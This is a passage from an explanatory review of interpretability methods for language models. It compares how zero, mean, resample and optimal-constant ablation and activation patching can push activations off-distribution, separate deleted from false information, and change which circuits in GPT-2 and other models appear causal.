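A patch can be natural where it is inserted but create an off-distribution state later in the network. For example, a head's whole output from another prompt is a natural vector, but its sum with the clean prompt's residual stream may never occur naturally.

In the two-number network, suppose the researcher checks only h2, the patched number. Its new value of 1 is natural, so this check misses the problem. The ReLU after it returns 0 on both natural inputs but 0.5 after the patch, so the researcher would find the problem by checking the ReLU's output.

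An off-distribution state can also leave the output unchanged. No input produces the state (1.2, 0.2), but its sum is 1.4, which is below 1.5, and its difference is 1, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output is 1, as for (1, 0). Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless for many claims if it doesn't change what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates computations that are normally inactive.

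Liu and Chen include a measure of how far an intervention pushes later layers off-distribution. For each layer after the patch, they find the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the final token's MLP activations across natural prompts with the same answer. They then calculate what share of the altered activation lies outside those directions, and average the shares over the layers. Unlike a check at the patched site, this measure can detect when a natural patched vector produces unnatural activations in later layers.

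### Why partial patches leave the natural distribution

The two-number network is contrived, but Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates leads to unnatural states in most geometries. Their simplest case is a disc. Suppose the natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r, and take two of them, the source c + u and the target c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. The patch gives the target the source's first coordinate, so the new state is

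c + (u1, v2)

and its distance from the centre is √(u1² + v2²). Neither u1 nor v2 can exceed r in size, so the distance is at most √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r. It reaches that maximum when u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). Both states are then on the edge of the disc, and the patch produces c + (r, r), well outside it.

The proof shows that some patches leave the disc, not that most do. If natural states fill the disc evenly and the researcher picks source and target at random, the probability that a patch leaves the disc is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9%.

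The general theorem covers any number of coordinates. Let M be the set of natural states, and let I1, I2 and so on be the sets of values that each coordinate takes somewhere in M. Patching never leaves M if and only if M contains every combination of these values:

M = I1 × I2 × … × Id

If every combination is natural, no patch can leave M. For the converse, we assume that no patch leaves M and choose any combination t1, t2, …, td, where each ti is the value of coordinate i in some natural state. We start with a natural state that has t1, patch in t2 from a natural state that has it, then t3, and so on. Each intermediate state is natural, and the last one is the combination we chose. In the two-number network, the values 0 and 1 allow four combinations but only two occur, so some patches must leave M.

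Grant and colleagues conclude that patching can take a state outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Their appendix proves this for convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. There are other exceptions among nonconvex sets. For example, the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) don't form a solid box, but no patch leaves the set. Whether a patch can leave a set depends on whether the coordinates constrain each other. If one coordinate's value rules out a value that another coordinate takes elsewhere in the set, a patch can combine the two.

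The theorem applies to whatever axes the researcher patches along, so changing the axes can sometimes keep patched states natural. If the natural states fill a square standing on its corner, patching single neurons can produce a state outside the square. Patching along the directions of its sides avoids this. If the natural states fill a disc, no choice of axes does. DAS learns its axes and could in principle find the ones that work for the square, but it is usually trained to produce the right output, not to keep states natural.

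### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by measuring three common methods. The first, mean-difference patching, shifts an activation by the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer. For sparse autoencoders, they replaced 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions. For DAS, they used 1,000 altered activations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

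Their main measure was the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats two sets of vectors as two heaps of earth and asks how far, on average, one would have to carry the first to turn it into the second. For two sets of N vectors each, it is

EMD = minimum over all pairings of (1/N) × Σ ‖h − ĥ‖

where h is a natural vector, ĥ is the altered vector paired with it, and ‖h − ĥ‖ is the straight-line distance between them.

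Two samples of natural activations also differ from each other, so the raw distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. The baseline was the EMD between the natural sample and the natural counterparts of the altered activations, which the intervention was meant to approximate. For a reconstruction, the counterpart was the autoencoder's input. For DAS, it was a natural activation in which the hypothesis's variables had the intended values.

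All three methods exceeded the baseline. This is good evidence that divergence is common, since the methods work quite differently and mean-difference patching is about as simple as an intervention can be. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence doesn't invalidate the methods or the claims researchers have based on them. They also found that EMD didn't always match how far apart the natural and altered activations looked in two-dimensional plots.

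Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about their own interventions. They studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at the confidence it states in an answer, and they intervened mainly at the line break just after the answer. To check for unnatural states, they compared altered and unaltered activations by the ratio of their lengths and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. As a baseline, they compared natural activations from 3,000 trials with one another.

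| Comparison at layer 25 | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Activation patching | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 or 1.04 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.992 or 0.994 | 0.91 or 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all of these lie well within natural variability, but their figures don't support this for the stronger steering. A similarity of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, while 95% of natural pairs are less than 4 degrees apart.

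The other similarities are within the range, but the range may be too easy to satisfy. Natural activations at this position are almost parallel, probably because they share a large component unrelated to the particular question. Suppose the shared component has length 100 and the question-specific component, perpendicular to it, has length 3. Reversing the question-specific component would still leave a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original activation.

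The figure for patching also leaves out the state most likely to be unnatural. In that experiment, the researchers replaced the initial vectors of all the answer's tokens with averages, then restored one clean activation at the line break. The table compares that activation with the one it replaced, but the clean activation is natural because it came from an ordinary run. No ordinary run combines it with an answer made of averaged vectors, and the comparison doesn't measure this combination.

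A control experiment gives better support for their view. Restoring the activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none, although the two replacements moved the activations by similar amounts. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model could still be responding unusually to a mixed state at the line break in particular.

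### What each distance can miss

The two-number network shows how far the usual measures can disagree. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural state. Local PCA distance uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It takes the natural states nearest to the altered one, finds their main directions of variation, and measures how far the altered state lies from the flat surface those directions span. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average, relative to how much natural states vary in that direction:

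D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the activation, μ is the average of natural activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much their entries vary, individually and together.

| State | How it could arise | Nearest neighbour | Local PCA | Mahalanobis | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Natural | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Mean ablation | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
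| (0, 0) | Zero ablation | 1 | 0.71 | Infinite | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Patching h2 | 1 | 0.71 | Infinite | 5 |
| (1.2, 0.2) | Small shift | 0.28 | 0.28 | Infinite | 1 |
| (5, −4) | Strong steering | 5.66 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Nearest-neighbour distance treats all directions alike, so it can't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), although only (1, 1) activates the ReLU. It also depends on the sample, because a rare but natural state looks distant if nothing similar was recorded.

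Local PCA distance ignores movement along the directions in which natural states vary. Both natural states lie on the line h1 + h2 = 1. The state (5, −4) is also on that line, so its local PCA distance is 0, even though it is far from any state the network produces.

Mahalanobis distance would catch that case, but it is always 0 for the average, so mean ablation looks more natural than the natural states, even if no input produces the average. Kumaran and colleagues make a related point about their own mean ablation, arguing that the average of high-confidence and low-confidence activations doesn't represent medium confidence. Mahalanobis distance also becomes infinite for any movement in a direction with no natural variation, including the small shift to (1.2, 0.2) that has no effect on the output. Liu and Chen avoid infinities by computing the distance over 200 main directions and adding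 a penalty for whatever lies outside them.

A sensible cut-off for Mahalanobis distance also depends on how many numbers the activation contains. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. By default, the library flags a patched activation if its distance exceeds 2. That is reasonable for a single number, where 2 means two standard deviations from the average. But for a vector of d numbers, the average squared distance of natural activations is d. In a component with 768 numbers, a typical natural activation is therefore about √768 ≈ 28 from the average, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly everything.

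EMD compares whole sets, so it can miss changes to individual activations. If a researcher swaps the complete states of the two inputs, the altered set is identical to the natural one and the EMD is 0, regardless of the activations in the rest of the network. If 1% of activations move a distance of 10 and the rest don't move, the EMD is at most 0.1.

A smaller change to an activation doesn't necessarily make the result more natural. Resample ablation inserts a value that really occurs, but on average it changes the activation more than mean ablation does. If a component's values have variance σ², replacing one with the mean gives an average squared change of σ², while replacing it with another value chosen at random gives 2σ². Kousar and Zia used resample ablation as an in-distribution check, but its changes were larger than those of the mean ablation they wanted to compare it with.

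Their scrambled changes also show how much the direction of a change matters when its size stays fixed. For each block, they took the change that mean ablation makes and shuffled its numbers among the channels, which preserves its size. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention to move information between positions, mean ablation of the first attention layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while the shuffled change lowered it by 10.1. In the next layer, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and the shuffled change by 5.4. In MambaVision, the two did almost equal damage on average.

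An altered state's distance from normal activations at the patched site gives limited information about how that state will affect later layers. In Liu and Chen's experiments, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances were poor at identifying interventions that produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

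## Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson examine how replacing a state affects the later computation, rather than measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones. They distinguish two kinds of damage.

Deletion removes the information the component carried about the current prompt, while spoofing inserts false information. The replacement value may lead later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may contradict information in the rest of the network. In the second case, later activations take values that never occurred in training, and the output may make no sense.

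Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. On x it gives the two labels probabilities of (1, 0), and on x′ it gives (0, 1). If an ablation only deletes the component's information, a sensible network should hedge and return (0.5, 0.5). To measure the damage, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities P with the altered ones Q:

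KL = Σ P × log(P / Q)

For the hedged answer on x, the divergence is log(1 / 0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead patches in the component's value from x′, the network returns (0, 1) and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the component's information about x, so the extra divergence comes from the false information that the patch inserts.

The patched state in this example is the one the network reaches on x′, so spoofing doesn't require an off-distribution state. Conversely, the state (1.2, 0.2) in the two-number network is off-distribution but leaves the output unchanged. Li and Janson therefore consider the usual complaint about off-distribution states too blunt. They also point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination that never occurs naturally.

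### The constant that does the least damage

To separate deletion from spoofing, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. They define the loss gap for a replacement value a as

Δ(a) = average over task prompts x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L is the KL divergence. Because they compare the altered model with the original model's outputs and not with the correct answers, the unaltered model has a loss of 0 and no ablation can do better.

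The phrase "without the component" limits the comparison to total ablations, which replace the component's value with one that does not depend on the prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes Δ(a).

No total ablation can have a smaller loss gap than Δ(a*). A total ablation draws its replacement value from a distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. (Zero and mean ablation draw the same value every time.) The ablation's loss gap is therefore the average of Δ(a) over the values it might draw. Since Δ(a) is never less than Δ(a*), the average can't be either. This proof doesn't apply to patching from a matched prompt, because there the replacement value can depend on the prompt.

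The invented head, which outputs 6 or 4 with equal probability, shows how this works. If the loss is the squared change in the logit difference, setting the head to a constant c gives

Δ(c) = 2 × (6 − c)² + 2 × (4 − c)²

Zero ablation gives a gap of 104 and mean ablation a gap of 4. Resample ablation inserts 6 or 4 at random and gives a gap of 8 either way. The best constant is 5, the same as the mean. On Li and Janson's account, deletion explains at most 4 points of damage in each case, and spoofing explains the remaining 100 points for zero ablation and 4 for resample ablation.

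The mean is optimal here because the later layers are linear and the loss is squared error. In most networks the later layers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice. Li and Janson therefore start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

### Results in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared replacements on the IOI task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. They fitted a separate constant for each token position. The matched prompts had the same wording but different, randomly chosen names. Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods rank the components by importance, with 1 meaning identical rankings.

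| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

If all of the excess over the optimal gap is spoofing, for a typical component spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resample ablation. Li and Janson conclude that these older methods mostly measure spoofing.

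They also count the high correlation with matched-prompt patching in favour of optimal ablation, because matched prompts share most of their words and so introduce few contradictions. This is moderate support, since the correlation concerns only the order of the components. The two methods give similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large for matched prompts, so they must disagree strongly about a minority of components.

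The differences also affect the search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a task. To test it, the researcher ablates all the other connections and measures how much the output changes. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and developed a search method that learns which ones to keep. For optimal ablation, the method fits the constants at the same time. They used the IOI task and Greater-Than, in which the model should complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

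For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than matched-prompt patching, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. The ablation method also changed how good hand-built circuits appeared. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit for IOI and 42% lower for Greater-Than. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit for IOI and 70% to 84% lower for Greater-Than.

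Li and Janson see this as evidence for their method, because researchers built those circuits from a detailed understanding of the model and probably included the important parts. But well-chosen constants could also make up for a circuit's missing parts, which would narrow the difference between a good circuit and a mediocre one.

Another application is factual recall. Meng and colleagues added noise to the words naming a subject and then restored clean activations one place at a time. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject's initial vectors with an optimised constant. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, which suggests that the noise did not remove all the information about the subject.

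The constant also located the model's recall of facts more sharply than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the best five-layer window with noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise the probability still missing after restoration, but that can't explain the lower recovery in the middle layers.

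These results weaken Meng and colleagues' claim that MLP layers at the subject's last token play a special role. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token alone recovered up to 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, so the subject's earlier tokens may matter more than they appeared to in the noise experiments.

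### Whether the excess damage is all spoofing

Some evidence for spoofing doesn't depend on optimal constants. The Greater-Than prompts all share one template, so a resampled activation comes from a sentence with nearly the same words in the same places. IOI prompts have several templates, so a resampled activation may come from a sentence with a different structure. Under resample ablation, the best circuits Li and Janson found had a loss of 0.056 on Greater-Than and 1.779 on IOI. The tasks differ in other ways, but contradictory words plausibly explain much of this gap.

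The claim that the whole excess is spoofing needs more support. Li and Janson argue that the optimal constant and, say, the mean carry equally little information about the prompt, so any extra damage from the mean must come from false information. But the optimal constant could also have a smaller gap because it helps the model in a way the original component never did.

This happens in the two-number network, whose natural states are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and whose output is h1 − h2 + 10 × ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5). Suppose the researcher ablates h2, leaves h1 alone and uses the squared change in output as the loss.

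| Replacement for h2 | Output on the first input | Output on the second input | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Resample, 0 or 1 | 1 or 5 | 0 or −1 | 4.25 |
| Optimal constant, about 0.561 | 1.05 | −0.56 | 0.098 |

Most of the damage from resample ablation is ordinary spoofing, because inserting 1 on the first input activates the ReLU. Inserting the mean never activates the ReLU, and the resulting outputs are a reasonable hedge. The optimal constant does better than the mean only because it activates the ReLU slightly on the first input, which brings the output back to about 1. So the difference of 0.15 between them comes from a computation that the unaltered network never uses.

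Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring unused mechanisms into play. They think this is unlikely for a complex task, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But a constant can shrink a gap without a complete spare mechanism if it triggers a small correction from an otherwise inactive part of the network, as in this example.

They also tested whether fitting constants amounts to retraining the model. They picked random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 connections and optimised the constants for everything outside them. The average loss was 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit found by their search. With mean ablation, the figures were 4.529 and 0.264. They trained the constants for 200 steps in this test instead of the usual 10,000. A smaller check suggested that longer training would help random circuits only slightly.

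This is good evidence that constants can't produce the behaviour from unrelated parts. It is weaker evidence about circuits that already contain most of the mechanism, where a constant would only need to supply the small part that is missing. The constants also helped random circuits, whose loss was 40% lower than under mean ablation.

How much a constant can help also depends on the loss. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which studies how to remove neurons at the lowest cost, derives the best constant for an approximate loss. If A is a neuron's activation on one input, g the slope of the loss at that activation and h its curvature, the best constant is

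c* = Σ(h × A) / Σh − Σg / Σh

with each sum taken over the inputs. The first term is an average that gives more weight to inputs on which the loss is sensitive to the activation. The second moves the constant in whatever direction improves performance on the task overall. Suppose the activations are 6 and 4, with curvatures of 3 and 1. If both slopes are 0, the constant is 5.5. If both are −2, it is 6.5, which is higher than either natural value.

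With Li and Janson's loss the slopes are always 0, because leaving the activation alone already gives the lowest possible loss. The second term can appear when researchers measure loss against the correct answers instead. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits its constants to correct answers to save computation. Circuits found with these constants scored about the same as those found with mean ablation and worse than those found with matched prompts. This is disappointing for optimal ablation, but the test used a simplified version that doesn't fit the constants jointly with the circuit.

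In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for a different sign of unwanted help by checking whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model, though their main concern was the circuits themselves. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of their 100,000 IOI prompts. The hand-built circuit reproduced only 10.0% of these mistakes with optimal constants fitted to the model's own outputs, and ranked the right name higher on the rest. It reproduced 15.2% with mean ablation and 40.6% with resample ablation.

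One would expect this pattern if the constants pushed the circuit towards the right answer, but other explanations are at least as likely. Mistakes are so rare on this task that they barely affect an average loss. On another task, predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, optimal constants reproduced 42.5% of the model's mistakes, compared with 35.8% for mean ablation and 38.9% for resample ablation. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of reproduced IOI mistakes under mean ablation from 14.2% to 75.1% by restoring attention heads that the circuit had left out.

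*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention, with the data determining the dose on each prompt. In the invented head, zero ablation moves the activation by 6 on one prompt and 4 on the other, while mean ablation moves it by 1 on both. On this view, some of what Li and Janson call spoofing might result from the size of the change rather than from any particular false message.

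### The best possible performance and what would have happened

Even if optimal constants gave no unwanted help, they would only show how well the model could do without a component. Researchers can choose the most favourable replacement when measuring that, but not when asking what the model would have done if the component had been different, which is the question most critics of ablation ask. The method doesn't require the constant to be a value the component ever takes, and in the two-number network the component never takes the value 0.561.

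For some purposes, the best possible performance is the right measure. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses optimal ablation to simplify small transformers before translating them into RASP, a programming language designed around transformer operations. The goal is a smaller model that behaves like the original, so constants that preserve the behaviour are useful wherever they come from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists optimal ablation among the alternatives to zero ablation, but uses zeros for its main experiments and the mean as a check.

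A large optimal gap is better evidence for explaining an output than a large zero-ablation gap, because it persists under the most favourable constant. It can still include some spoofing because, as Li and Janson note, if a component always carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that represents missing information to later layers.

A small optimal gap is harder to interpret. Suppose a head outputs 1 whenever a name should come next and 0 otherwise, and later layers add five times that output to the logit of every name. On IOI prompts a name should always come next, so the head always outputs 1. The best constant is therefore 1 and the loss gap is 0, even though removing the head's contribution would lower every name's logit by 5 and might make the model choose an ordinary word instead. Mean ablation over IOI prompts would also leave the output at 1 and miss the head. Zero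 ablation would detect it, using a value the head outputs on other text. The resulting damage is spoofing by Li and Janson's definition, because 0 falsely indicates that no name is due, but it is also how a researcher would discover what the head does.

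## How the choice of replacement changes which components appear causal

Zero and mean ablation lead to different conclusions about the head that raises every name's logit. Researchers have found similar discrepancies in published results, first about where a model recalls facts and later about whole circuits. The comparisons from 2022 to 2024 are dated because they used small models such as GPT-2, but much of the argument over replacements still relies on them.

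### Noise and the location of factual recall

Meng and colleagues used their noise method to compare the MLP and attention layers of GPT-2 XL. At the last token of the subject, restoring clean MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

In a second experiment, they restored a clean state at one layer but held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while processing its last token. They also reported that the method was robust to different noise settings.

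*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the method. It applies noise of the same relative strength to four models that work differently from GPT and finds a similar early site at the subject's last token.

### Swapped tokens in place of noise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the factual recall experiment but corrupted the prompt by replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with a similar subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token.

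With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects, whether the metric was probability or the logit difference. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapped tokens gave the sharper result.

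Restoring several layers at once also made the peak more prominent. With noise, the joint effect of a group of layers peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. So the evidence for a special site in the middle layers depended on both the noise and the grouping.

Zhang and Nanda ran a similar comparison on 500 IOI prompts. They either added noise to the repeated name (the second "Mary" in the usual example) or replaced it with the other name. They then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect across heads. The table shows how many heads they detected in each class of Wang and colleagues' circuit when they measured effects by the probability of the right name.

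| Class of head | What the heads do | Detected with swapped tokens | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the answer to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that a name has occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
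| Induction heads | Also help to detect the repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With the logit difference, the counts agreed for four of the five classes, so some of the disagreement comes from using probabilities. After the swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. The missing negative name mover had an effect of −0.022, which fell short of the −0.027 cut-off for detection. With noise, the probability starts at 0.13, so it can fall further.

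Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise also disrupts the model's internal workings. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they kept this pattern but with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

The divided attention is weak evidence of disruption. Noise on the second "Mary" hides which name is repeated, and a head working normally without this information might well divide its attention equally. In Li and Janson's terms, the noise would then be deleting information, while the swap inserts false information.

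Zhang and Nanda got better evidence by restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads and measuring recovery on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. Recovery was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. If noise only deleted information, restoring these heads should have worked at least as well as it did after a swap, which leaves evidence for the wrong name in the rest of the network. The lower recovery suggests that noise disturbed something else the name movers need.

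Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and recommend swapping tokens where possible, because the corrupted prompts are then ordinary text. Swapping tokens keeps the corrupted run natural, but the patched run still combines activations from two prompts.

### Scores for published circuits

When researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, they call the share of the behaviour that remains its faithfulness. For IOI, this is

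faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies that used ablation or patching and found that no two used the same method. They differed, among other things, in what they replaced, at which tokens, and with what.

One of these choices is whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component, and ablating it changes its output for every later component. An edge is a connection from one component to another, and ablating it changes only what the second receives from the first. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, with A feeding B and B feeding C. Ablating all nodes outside the circuit leaves the direct connection from A to C intact, even though the circuit doesn't include it. Ablating all edges outside the circuit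 removes that connection.

Wang and colleagues specified the edges of their IOI circuit but tested it by ablating nodes. They used mean ablation at specific tokens and obtained a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token lowered the scores further.

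Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and obtained much higher scores, which also varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of per cent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit matches the model poorly on many prompts.

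They found similar problems with a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions. When they ablated edges, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation.

The difference was especially large for a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, far below its accuracy with mean ablation. Random guessing among the three sports should be right a third of the time, and the model did score about 33% when Miller and colleagues replaced all its activations with means. Accuracy fell below chance with resample ablation because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

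A score of 0% therefore shows only that whatever information the circuit carries about the sport can't outweigh false information from the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers were trying to locate factual recall, not to find a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute their hypothesis.

The replacement also affects how large a circuit needs to be. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) wanted to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for one task. Their algorithm starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time. It permanently removes a component if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the original output by less than a chosen threshold.

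One task was to supply the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". With zero ablation, the researchers could remove only about 20% of the model, not counting its vocabulary tables, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving all the MLP layers but just two attention heads. Another version, with three heads and six MLP layers, was 66% smaller than the original and had an accuracy of 83.6%. The general pattern was the same for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks.

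García-Carrasco and colleagues give two explanations for the extra components. Zero ablation is more likely to push later components off-distribution, so removing a part can do damage that has nothing to do with the task. It also removes supporting information that is the same on every prompt, such as the positions of the words in the acronym task, so the circuit must include the heads that provide it. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra components are an artefact, as the first explanation implies, or part of how the model does the task, as the second implies.

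Circuits found with mean ablation are also less self-sufficient than they look, because the algorithm replaces each removed component's output with a constant, its average. The model with two attention heads still receives the average outputs of the other 142.

### Whether the ablation determines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine the best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to build the behaviour from nothing, so it must include the parts that detect that a name should come next. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the mean activations already supply this information, and the circuit only has to select the right name.

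One example uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct mechanism in advance. The program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The network uses one of its edges only to pass on the characters' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves this information intact. The circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

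Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, then tested three search algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation. All three appeared to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes, all three recovered it perfectly.

One objection is that mean ablation is not well defined until the researcher names a dataset. Mean ablation over IOI prompts misses the head that outputs 1 when a name is due. But if a name comes next at 2% of positions in general text, the head's average there is 0.02, and replacing 1 with 0.02 lowers every name's logit by 4.9. Zero ablation lowers them by 5. Mean ablation over general text can therefore give almost the same result as zero ablation, without assuming that zero has any special status.

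The objection refines the reply but doesn't refute it, since the researcher can choose a dataset that suits the question. With that addition, the reply resolves the disagreement in the Tracr example and explains some of the difference in circuit size between zero and mean ablation. It also explains why almost every method detected all three name movers when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names in IOI prompts instead of the repeated one. Changing the repeated name shows which parts respond to the repetition, while changing the other two shows which parts process the names themselves.

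Miller and colleagues drew both their means and their resampled values from sentences with three unrelated names, so mean and resample ablation preserved the same constant information and removed the same varying information, but the scores still differed. The more natural explanation is spoofing, in which the resampled values introduce evidence for a wrong answer. One could instead describe resample ablation as a harder task, in which the circuit must overcome that evidence, but few researchers set out to study that task.

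The reply doesn't settle the dispute over factual recall either. Meng and colleagues used noise to hide the prompt's subject, and Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects for much the same purpose, but only noise produced a clear peak. If noise disrupts other processing, the two experiments differ in their side effects as well as in what they test.

The view that different replacements answer different questions also can't explain why the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. Using more prompts gives a better estimate of the same average, so the question stays the same.

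Treating the ablation as part of the task also makes a claim harder to test if the researcher doesn't choose the question in advance, because almost any result can then count as the right answer to some question.

### Circuits found from repeated searches

More recent studies repeat the whole circuit search under different conditions, so researchers can compare the effect of the replacement with variation from other sources, such as different prompts.

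Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect varied greatly from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. Most searches instead estimate these effects with edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output measure. For these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

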